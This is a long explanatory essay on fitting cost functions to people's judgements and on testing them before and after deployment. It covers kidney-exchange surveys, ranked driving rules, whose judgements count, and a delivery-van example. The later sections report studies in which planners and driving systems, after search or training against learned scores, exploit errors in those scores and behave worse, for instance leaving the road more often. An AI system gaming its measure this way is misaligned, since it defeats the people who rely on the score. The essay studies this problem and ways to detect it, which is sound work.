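Most surveys make people pick one of two patients. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, let 62 people answer "flip a coin" instead, while another 60 had to pick a patient. Each person answered the same 15 questions.

The people who could flip a coin did so in 30 per cent of their answers. Discarding those answers, as is common, puts support for the more popular patient at 89 per cent. Counting each as half a vote for each patient puts it at 77 per cent. People who had to choose picked the more popular patient 83 per cent of the time, which differs significantly from both figures. If the two groups were otherwise alike, those who wanted to flip a coin would have picked the more popular patient about 71 per cent of the time when forced to choose, which suggests that they had a preference but didn't think it should decide the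 outcome.

The researchers illustrate this with two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. When people had to choose, they overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, but when they could flip a coin, most did. A program fitted to the forced choices would give the two patients very different scores, because Bradley–Terry scores reflect how consistently people choose a patient, not how important they think the difference is. For the same reason, Freedman and colleagues warn that a score of 1 against 0.236 doesn't mean that saving the first patient is four times as important.

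In a larger study, McElfresh and colleagues fitted several models to the answers of 106 people who had flipped a coin at least once. A rule of flipping when the patients were nearly equal fitted best for 27 per cent of participants, and a rule of flipping when both patients were highly deserving fitted best for 21 per cent. A neural network, which doesn't explain why people flip, fitted best for another 28 per cent. A program that treats every coin flip as a tie would therefore be wrong about many people.

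### When the same person answers differently

Boerstler and colleagues asked people the same questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial cases, people's answers differed from their usual ones about 10 to 18 per cent of the time. On the easy cases in the larger of two experiments, they differed at most 1 per cent of the time.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. The average rate ranged from 6 to 20 per cent across cases and was higher for cases with more trade-offs. The researchers also trained a separate model on each person's answers. These models were wrong 16 percentage points more often for the least stable group than for the most stable one.

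The choice formula treats all such changes as random error, which implies that two sessions a week apart should agree as well as two sessions a day apart. But agreement between models fitted to different sessions fell slightly as the gap grew, which suggests that some people's priorities were shifting. Many people came to rely more on the attribute they considered most important. They may have worked out what they believed, or they may have become tired and stopped reading the others. Keswani and colleagues point out that a designer should follow the later answers in the first case and the earlier ones in the second, and that the choices alone don't show which case applies.

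Interviews can help by prompting people to reconsider their judgements. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two participants changed their minds about whether dependants should matter when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Another came to treat working hours as a sign of the patient's quality of life after the transplant. A one-time survey with no follow-up questions would have recorded opinions that these people gave up after a few minutes' thought.

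### Ranking the rules of the road

*The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a ranked list of rules matches people's judgements of driving. Its 65 participants watched pairs of simulated drives through the same traffic and picked the more reasonable one, giving 40,560 answers about 1,682 pairs. Experts who had not seen the answers ranked 14 rules, such as avoiding collisions, keeping clear of pedestrians and staying in lane. Under this ranking, the better drive is the one whose most serious breach is of a less important rule. If both drives' most serious breaches are of the same rule, the drive with the smaller breach is better.

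In Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, a new ranking of driving rules, arranged in groups, was tested on the same pairs.

| Way of predicting the crowd's choice | Correct |
|---|---|
| Experts' ranking, with a small decision tree for pairs it can't compare | 78.4% |
| Weighted sum of breaches, fitted to the answers | 79.1% |
| New ranking from 2026 | 80.9% |
| Random forest, a model that is hard to interpret | 82.3% |
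| Median participant's agreement with the crowd | 84.1% |

The rankings did about as well as the weighted sum, so these data don't show whether people treat the rules as strict priorities or trade them off. No method could be expected to do much better than the participants themselves, who split 60 to 40 or closer on 180 of the pairs. Some of the disagreement arose because the videos didn't always show clearly whether there had been a collision.

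Chang and colleagues then let the order of the rule groups vary from one traffic situation to another, keeping the most safety-critical group on top. Agreement rose to about 86 per cent. But each situation has only about 18 pairs, and the program chose the best of 24 possible orders using the same answers it was scored on. The 86 per cent therefore doesn't show how well the method would predict new judgements.

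In one situation, several pedestrians walked close to the car, and the original ranking favoured swerving to keep away from them. Most people wanted the car to hold its course, apparently because the pedestrians had caused the problem. The ranking was based on how close the car came to people, not on who was responsible. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) had already suggested a remedy for collisions by separating the rule for those the car causes from the rule for those others cause, and ranking the first higher.

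### Whose judgements count

In the United States, a committee sets the priorities for the national kidney exchange. Freedman objects that its method is opaque and excludes most of the people the exchange serves. An online survey is more open, but it isn't necessarily more representative. The 289 people who compared patients had an average age of 37, and the oldest was 70, so few of them belonged to the older group that their answers put at a disadvantage. The driving study accepted only people who reported driving more than 20,000 miles in North America, which left out pedestrians who don't drive.

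Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using their scores in a real exchange. They would want patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff to take part, with expert advice on matters like the outlook for someone whose skin cancer is in remission. But they doubt that medical training helps anyone judge how much it should matter that a patient has small children.

The result can depend on how people's answers are combined, even when everyone agrees on who should be asked. Suppose three people think the van's w should be 0, and two think it should be 4. The first three rank the routes A, C, B, and the other two rank them C, B, A.

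| Way of combining the judgements | Route chosen |
|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair of routes | A, which beats each of the others by 3 to 2 |
| Borda count (2 points for a first place, 1 for a second) | C, with 7 points against 6 for A and 2 for B |
| Average w, which is 1.6 | C |

The majority vote does not reflect that A is the last choice of two people, while C is nobody's last choice. The kidney study in effect used a Borda count. Because everyone compared every pair, the separate scores rank the patients by how often people chose them.

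WeBuildAI, a 2018 project by Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, explicitly uses a Borda count to choose who receives food from a donation delivery service. People with a stake in the service each build a model of their own views about who should receive a donation. For each delivery, the models rank the possible recipients, and the Borda count combines the rankings. Individual views stay separate until that point, so each person can check the model that votes for them. However, the rankings can reflect only the features included in the models.

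### Whether a majority can create an obligation

One reason to rely on people's judgements is the lack of a better authority. Freedman and colleagues point out that ethicists disagree about which moral theory is right, so a designer who programs one into a machine imposes a disputed view. Simple principles can also go badly wrong. A computer told to minimize harm might calculate that killing everybody would minimize it in the long run.

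Another argument, a statistical one, treats votes as evidence about the right answer. If 289 people judge independently and each has a 55 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 96 per cent of the time. But if a shared prejudice lowers each person's chance to 45 per cent, the majority will be right only about 4 per cent of the time.

The kidney study tried to exclude prejudice by using only attributes that people considered relevant. Most participants rejected race, so the program doesn't use it, although the researchers accept that subtler bias may remain. But this safeguard depends on the opinions of the same kind of people whose prejudice it is meant to exclude. If most of them had approved of using race, the program would have used it. The obvious response is to exclude race regardless of the survey results, which means accepting that some obligations don't depend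 on a vote. Boerstler and colleagues also cite Rogowski and John, who argue that common ways of combining preferences about healthcare may not produce equitable results.

The people who changed their minds in interviews give another reason for doubt. Someone who decides on reflection that dependants should matter usually thinks their first answer was mistaken. If holding an opinion were enough to make it correct, that first answer couldn't have been mistaken, and it is hard to see why adding up many such opinions would be enough to make the result correct.

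A defender of surveys can reply that a majority may have the authority to decide even when it is wrong, as in an election. Somebody has to break the ties in a kidney exchange, and a fair vote may be better than an opaque committee. This is a good argument for a fair vote, but a seven-minute survey of strangers isn't one, because it doesn't give those affected a say, a chance to hear one another's reasons or a way to reverse the decision later.

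Surveys are therefore most useful for deciding how to weigh considerations against each other when everyone already accepts them as relevant. The dispatcher could reasonably ask residents and drivers how long a detour is worth making to avoid a small risk of entering the school street. But if they voted 80 to 20 to drive past the gate while children were leaving, the children would be in just as much danger, and their parents would still have a legitimate complaint.

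## Testing a learned cost function before and after deployment

Suppose a new version of the van's map includes a paved link across a pedestrian square. The link creates route E, which takes 9 minutes and passes no houses. Its cost is 9 for any w, so the planner ranks it first, ahead of even the industrial-estate route, which costs 10.5. No driver ever crossed the square, so nobody thought to measure crossings, and the cost function treats the link as an ordinary street without houses.

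The dispatcher can test the cost function in six ways:

| Test | What it can show | Does it catch route E? |
|---|---|---|
| Predict choices kept out of the fitting | Whether the weights predict similar choices | No, because no recorded choice included E |
| Match routes kept out of the fitting | Whether the planner's routes resemble people's | Not if the test uses the old map |
| Show people the trade-off rates | Whether the people concerned accept them | Only if somebody mentions the square |
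| Run the planner in simulation | Problems that build up over a trip | Only if the simulator includes pedestrians |
| Search for cheap plans that people reject | Gaps in the cost function | Yes, if the search uses the new map |
| Monitor the van in use | Errors that the other tests missed | Yes, but only after the van has crossed the square |

### Choices and routes kept out of the fitting

The easiest test is to set aside some recorded choices, fit w and β to the rest, and measure how well the fitted model predicts the choices set aside. If the dispatcher wants to know how well it predicts new drivers' choices, the test should set aside all of certain drivers' trips, not just some trips from each driver.

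A learned cost function with a low average error can still be badly wrong about some routes. Suppose people consider crossing the square as bad as an hour's delay, so that E's true cost is 69. If one in 1,000 test routes crosses the square, missing this penalty adds only 0.06 minutes to the average error. But a planner that can choose E will choose it every time, and each trip will be 57.5 minutes worse than with C. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proved that a low enough average error guarantees good behaviour, but that at any fixed level of error there are data for which the guarantee fails. The paper found similar problems when training also keeps the system close to a reference policy.

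Matching whole plans also has a weakness, because closeness to a human's path is a poor guide to how well a system drives. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for seven driving systems and found no significant correlation between the two. The system whose plans were closest to the human paths had the second-worst score when it drove in a simulator. A score that checks each short plan for collisions, progress and similar things predicted simulator results much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. It still ranked one very cautious system third, though that system came fifth in the simulator, which penalizes slow driving.

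A mismatch can also mean that the planner has found a better option, for instance by taking the industrial-estate road before any driver knew about it. The mismatches are therefore worth examining individually as well as counting.

### Reading out the trade-off rates

The dispatcher can turn the weights into sentences and show them to drivers, residents and customers. At w = 1, one sentence would be "The van will take up to one minute longer to avoid a kilometre of houses." A resident who thinks one minute is far too little can say so before the van makes its first trip. Showing two routes that have equal cost at this weight would make the sentence easier to judge.

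This test can expose a bad weight even when the cost function predicts drivers' choices well, because those choices may not reflect what residents want. But the square has no weight, so none of the sentences mention it. The dispatcher should therefore also ask what is missing from the list.

### Two vehicles side by side

*Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (Morales and Ferreri, October 2026) reported a cost function that predicted people's choices well but still needed changes. Ten pairs of people talked while driving single-person powered mobility vehicles along office corridors, producing 409 minutes of recordings.

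The researchers drew 900 samples from the ten pairs. For each sample, they generated the movements the vehicle could have made over the next three seconds, and treated the one closest to the driver's actual movement as the driver's choice. They then fitted the weights with the maximum entropy method.

| Weights | Average log-likelihood | Typical probability of the driver's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | −4.774 | 0.8% |
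| Equal weights | −3.786 | 2.3% |
| Fitted weights | −3.346 | 3.5% |
| Fitted weights, tested on pairs left out of the fitting | −3.360 | 3.5% |

The learned cost function fit new people almost as well as the people it was trained on. The researchers still changed several weights before running the planner, because a fit to single instants misses effects that build up over a run, such as the two vehicles swapping sides or spinning in place. The likelihoods in the table therefore describe a cost function that the final planner doesn't use.

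Under the final weights, being 0.1 metres per second off the preferred speed is as bad as being about 22 cm off the preferred distance from the partner. A passenger could judge that trade-off, but the planner has so far run only in simulation.

In 48 simulated runs, half of them with obstacle layouts that no driver had encountered, neither vehicle hit a wall or a cone. If the runs were independent, that result is still compatible with a collision rate of up to about 6 per cent. Hard constraints partly explain the result, since a vehicle may make only movements that leave it able to brake in time, and it stops if no such movement exists.

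In a clear corridor, the simulated pair stayed in a good position for conversation 81 to 92 per cent of the time, compared with 53 to 56 per cent for the human drivers. The drivers alternated between riding close together on a diagonal and riding further apart, level with each other. The cost function has a single preferred distance, so the planner chose one between those two, which was harmless here.

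### What happens when plans follow one another

Morales and Ferreri also compared several rules for choosing a movement when the partner is choosing too. Against the recordings, an optimistic rule came 4 cm closer to the drivers' actual positions than the researchers' preferred rule. That advantage disappeared when both simulated vehicles used the optimistic rule, because their assumptions about each other couldn't both be true.

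Repeated planning can also go wrong with only one vehicle. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, studied driving systems before and after further training to raise a driving score. Training one of them, Qwen-Drive, raised its score by 0.136 (on a scale from 0 to 1) when the simulator used a controller to follow each plan. When the simulator moved the car exactly as planned, the same training lowered the score by 0.388, and the car left the road in 111 runs, up from 26.

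An earlier set of runs suggests how this can happen. In about 83 per cent of the trained system's plans, the car would soon slow down. But the system replanned every half second, and in 196 scenes every new plan set a higher speed than the previous plan had for the same moment. Before training, this happened in one scene. Each plan looked sensible alone, so testing single plans would have missed the problem.

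Hu and colleagues warn that a planner that works perfectly in a simulator may fail on the road because the sensors, the vehicle or other people behave slightly differently there. A simulation of route E would also need to include pedestrians, because otherwise the van would cross an empty square without incident.

### Why a harder search can choose a worse plan

The learned cost of a plan is its true cost plus an error. A planner looks for the plan with the lowest learned cost, so it favours plans whose true cost has been underestimated.

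More candidates make this worse in two ways. First, the list is more likely to include a badly misjudged plan. If the generator proposes a route like E once in 500 draws, the chance that at least one appears is 2 per cent with 10 draws and 86 per cent with 1,000. Second, even when errors are small, choosing the plan with the lowest estimated cost favours plans whose costs are underestimated, and a longer list tends to contain larger underestimates. If all the plans are equally good and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one minute, then with 10 plans the chosen one seems, on average, 1.5 minutes better than it is, and with 1,000 plans it seems 3.2 minutes better. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse.

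Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, derived the worst case. If the planner picks the single best-looking of N plans, then

true gain ≥ predicted gain − σ × √(N − 1)

where both gains are relative to picking at random, and σ is the standard deviation of the errors across the candidates. If the predicted scores also follow a bell curve, the predicted gain grows very slowly, from about 3.3 standard deviations of the scores at 256 candidates to about 4.3 at 10,000. The possible loss grows from 16σ to 100σ. This much loss occurs only if the error falls almost entirely on the chosen plan, as it does with route E.

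A search that improves plans step by step can also move towards plans for which the learned cost is wrong. Liu and colleagues tracked such a search on a simulated robot, using a cost based on the predicted distance to a goal. The robot's actual error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 over the first 10 steps. After 90 steps it was 23.4, although the predicted cost had kept improving.

### Measured cases

In November 2026, Bakshi and Bose measured the effect with rewards learned from comparisons. Their planner starts from a policy that copies recorded behaviour, tries 256 random variations of its plan, takes a weighted average of them, and carries out the first action of that average. A gentle search spreads the weight over many plans, while a hard search gives nearly all of it to those the planner scores highest. The figures are the true reward earned, so higher is better.

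| Task and source of the comparisons | Copied policy | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner, 2,000 from a crowd | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| One-legged hopper, 2,000 from a crowd | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 simulated | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Opening a drawer, 300 from one person | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
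| Sliding a plate, 500 simulated | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

The last column shows that the learned reward caused most of the damage. The exception is the hopper, which often fell over even with the true reward because the planner looked only 20 steps ahead.

The reward learned from one person's answers predicted 97 per cent of the held-out choices, the best result in the study. Yet when the planner searched hard, the robot failed to open the drawer in all 20 runs. The researchers traced much of the trouble to the 55 of 300 comparisons in which the person had been unable to choose. The robot opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs when they used every pair in the correct order, but never when they left out the undecided pairs, even with all the others in the correct order. A planner compares many nearly equal plans, which people can't easily order.

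Adding candidates also hurt in a simpler test, where a scorer chose among random variations of a single action. With 16 candidates, a scorer trained on 500 comparisons did worse than a random choice, but one trained on 2,000 beat a random choice at every number of candidates. Searching hard also helped in a task where the robot opened a window, so a planner can search hard if its scorer is good enough for the task.

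With driving planners too, searching for paths that a learned scorer rates highly can help or hurt, depending on how the scorer was trained. Xu, Zablocki and colleagues (2026) tested two scorers in *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving*. Searching with a scorer that had learned only from a fixed list of trajectories cut a planner's driving score from 54.6 to 24.7. Searching with one that had learned to judge freely generated paths raised the score to 56.3, and it also improved the six other planners in the study. On the one planner where the researchers varied the number of search rounds, results were best after five rounds and then declined.

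*DriveTTO* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar search that checks every change against a path it has kept in reserve. The search reduced the share of driving scenes scoring zero from 1.63 to 1.13 per cent.

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Duan and colleagues, 2022) described learned rewards that failed when researchers reused them to train a new policy from scratch.

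### Looking for plans that people would reject

Minimizing cost can lead the planner to routes that the cost function wrongly scores as good, so the dispatcher should search for these routes before deployment. The test should search more thoroughly than the van's planner will, on many maps, including ones with new links and closed roads. The most useful plans to show people are those with a much lower cost than any route a driver took on the same trip. For example, Route E has a cost of 9, while the best recorded route has a cost of 11.5. Experienced drivers may not have taken Route E because they didn't know about the road, or because they had a reason to avoid it that the cost function leaves out.

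Another useful test is to construct plans that differ in something the score doesn't measure. Zhu and colleagues made 42 pairs of driving plans that were nearly identical on everything a common driving score measures, but only one plan in each pair went down the wrong side of the road, for an average of 8.8 metres. The scores within a pair differed by an average of 0.00002. After training to raise that score, several systems drove on the wrong side more often, but one did so less often, so leaving a behaviour out of the score doesn't always make it worse.

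A score can also miss errors that occur between the moments it covers. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a score, based on human ratings, that depends on a car's planned position only after 3 and 5 seconds. A plan can go wrong in between without losing points. For training, the researchers added checks after 1, 2 and 4 seconds.

A further check shows whether a bad plan comes from the planner's search or its cost function. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) take a plan that is known to work and calculate its cost. If it costs less than every plan the planner tried, the planner should search more. If it costs more than the bad plan, the problem is the cost function, and more searching won't help. The van has this second problem, because C costs more than E. In a task where a robot pushed a block, 17 of 20 failures were the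 kind that more searching might fix, but in a set of robot-arm tasks, none were.

### Remedies and what they cost

A common remedy is to train several scorers and penalize plans on which they disagree. Bakshi and Bose compared this with a rule that limits how hard the planner searches. Their rule checks how often the scorer correctly orders the plans in 100 pairs of the planner's own candidates.

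| Hard search with | Drawer, simulated answers | Drawer, one person's answers | Plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Five scorers, with a penalty for disagreement | 801 | 261 | 406 |
| Search limited by the 100 pairs | 840 | 852 | 959 |
| No search, only the copied policy | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |

The five scorers had learned from the same answers, so they shared mistakes, and their disagreement understated the true error by a factor of up to 2.8. They would not disagree at all about route E, because every version of the van's cost function gives it a cost of 9. Being pessimistic about w therefore doesn't help when the cost function is missing a feature. Some planners use an ensemble optimistically while they are still learning. *Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026) uses the most optimistic prediction when exploring and the median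 when setting learning targets. That makes sense in a simulator, but a van shouldn't explore in a crowded square.

Limiting the search was the safest remedy, but on these tasks it never beat the copied policy, and some of the benefit in the window task was lost. The 100 pairs also need a good judge. The researchers mostly judged them with the true reward, which a real robot doesn't have. When the person who had supplied the original answers judged the pairs, the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. With a different person as judge, it opened every time, though the planner hardly searched.

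Staying near demonstrated plans has a similar drawback. A van that keeps to streets its drivers have used would avoid E but also miss the industrial-estate road. Xu and colleagues penalize paths that stray from the original planner's choice, and removing the penalty lowered the score by more than 4 points. They also tried stopping the search when the scorer's confidence fell, and accepting a new path only if the original planner's own scorer preferred it. With the unsuitable scorer, this raised the driving score from 24.7 to 54.2, just below its original level.

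Asking a person makes it possible to tell these two roads apart. The van could ask whenever a plan uses a link that no driver has used. Suppose there is a probability q that people would reject E, that wrongly taking it is as bad as an hour's delay, and that asking costs one minute. The expected costs are

take E = 9 + 60q

take C = 11.5

ask, then take E or C = 10 + 2.5q

Asking is best when q is between about 2 and 60 per cent. Below that range the question isn't worth the minute it takes, and above it the van should take C without asking. The calculation assumes the person's answer is right. People in the Planorama study were bad at predicting which plan would work, so the van should ask whether crossing the square is acceptable, not whether it is quicker.

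The answer is also new data, but refitting the old formula to it would make the cost function worse. E is better than C on both minutes and houses, so only a w below −4 or a mistake can explain why a driver prefers C. The program would lower w, β or both. A choice that no sensible weight can explain is a sign of a missing feature, and somebody has to add the square before refitting.

When the features are adequate, correcting the planner's own plans is a good use of people's time. Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 comparisons on plans from a first version of the planner. With a hard search, the planner then scored 834 instead of 504 on the drawer task. With the five scorers as well, it scored 975, better than the copied policy. *SAFER* (2026) describes a driving planner that gets labels for bad plans by staging failures for an expert to annotate, and then refines its estimates in the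 situations its own choices lead to. The drawback of this approach is that the planner has to make mistakes, preferably in a simulator.

### Measuring the distance between two cost functions

Researchers can also compare two cost functions without running a planner. *EPIC*, a method from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), first removes differences that can't affect the best plan, such as the tolls and refunds that cancel out along a route. It then calculates the correlation ρ between what remains of the two functions:

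distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance between two cost functions is 0 if they are equivalent and 1 if they are opposites. A small distance limits how much worse a planner can do by using one function in place of the other.

A simplified version for the van compares the total costs of whole routes, in which any tolls cancel. On routes A, B and C, the cost functions with w = 1 and w = 5 are 0.79 apart, although both select C, so a large distance does not prove that behaviour will differ. A small distance can also mislead if the comparison leaves out plans on which the two functions differ. If the learned function has w = 1 and the true one also adds 60 for crossing the square, the distance between them is 0 on A, B and C, but 0.96 when E is included.

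Later methods account for what can happen in the environment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that *EPIC* can be unreliable because it ignores this. In the experiments in *STARC* (2023), a family of distances that accounts for the environment tracked the worst possible loss much more closely than *EPIC* did. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) adapts the idea to records that cover few of the possible situations.

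*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends such distances for offline tests when the true reward is available. The true reward isn't available for people's preferences, so the distance is more useful for comparing two learned functions, such as those fitted to drivers and to residents, or this year's function and last year's.

### Monitoring a planner in use

One obvious thing to monitor is whether plans turn out as predicted. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares each plan's predicted reward with the reward the simulated robot then received. Every planner overestimated the reward by about 2 points, and the strongest optimizer did so no more than the others. This is some evidence against the idea that a better search always exploits errors more.

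But this check uses the planner's own measure of success. The planner predicts 9 minutes and no houses for Route E, and the van's trip matches. The dispatcher also has to record things that the cost function doesn't count, such as complaints, near misses and drivers taking over. Morales and Ferreri had a similar problem when their simulated vehicles drove into cones because a software delay had kept the cones' positions from reaching the planner. They found nothing wrong when they checked for contact using what the planner had perceived, and discovered the fault only when they used the cones' true positions.

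Preferences can also change. Suppose the drivers' w rises from 1 to 3 because more families have moved into the area. The share who take the planner's top-ranked route, C, rises from 59 to 80 per cent, so the planner seems to be doing better. But the share who take B also rises, from 5 to 18 per cent, which the old weight doesn't predict, and the average prediction loss rises from 0.83 to 0.98. The dispatcher should therefore monitor the loss as well as how often drivers agree with the planner. If C closed, the planner would send the van along A based on the old weight, but the drivers would now prefer B.

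The planner can also change the records it learns from. Suppose the van's screen starts recommending C, and half of the 100 drivers follow the recommendation without thinking while the other half choose as before. In the new records, 18 per cent take A, 2.5 per cent B and 79.5 per cent C. Fitting these gives w = 1.33 and β = 1.48, up from 1.0 and 0.99 with the original choices. The new values imply that drivers mind houses more and make fewer mistakes, although nobody's preferences have changed. Some of this effect may be present in the trips used to train Google's route model.

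To separate habit from preference, the dispatcher can hide the recommendation on a small random share of trips and fit the weights only to those trips. Some drivers will then have to find their own route, and those who have followed C for a year may keep following it out of habit. The dispatcher can also ask drivers and residents to make the same comparisons every few months. If their answers change, asking why would help show whether they have new reasons or have merely got used to the van.
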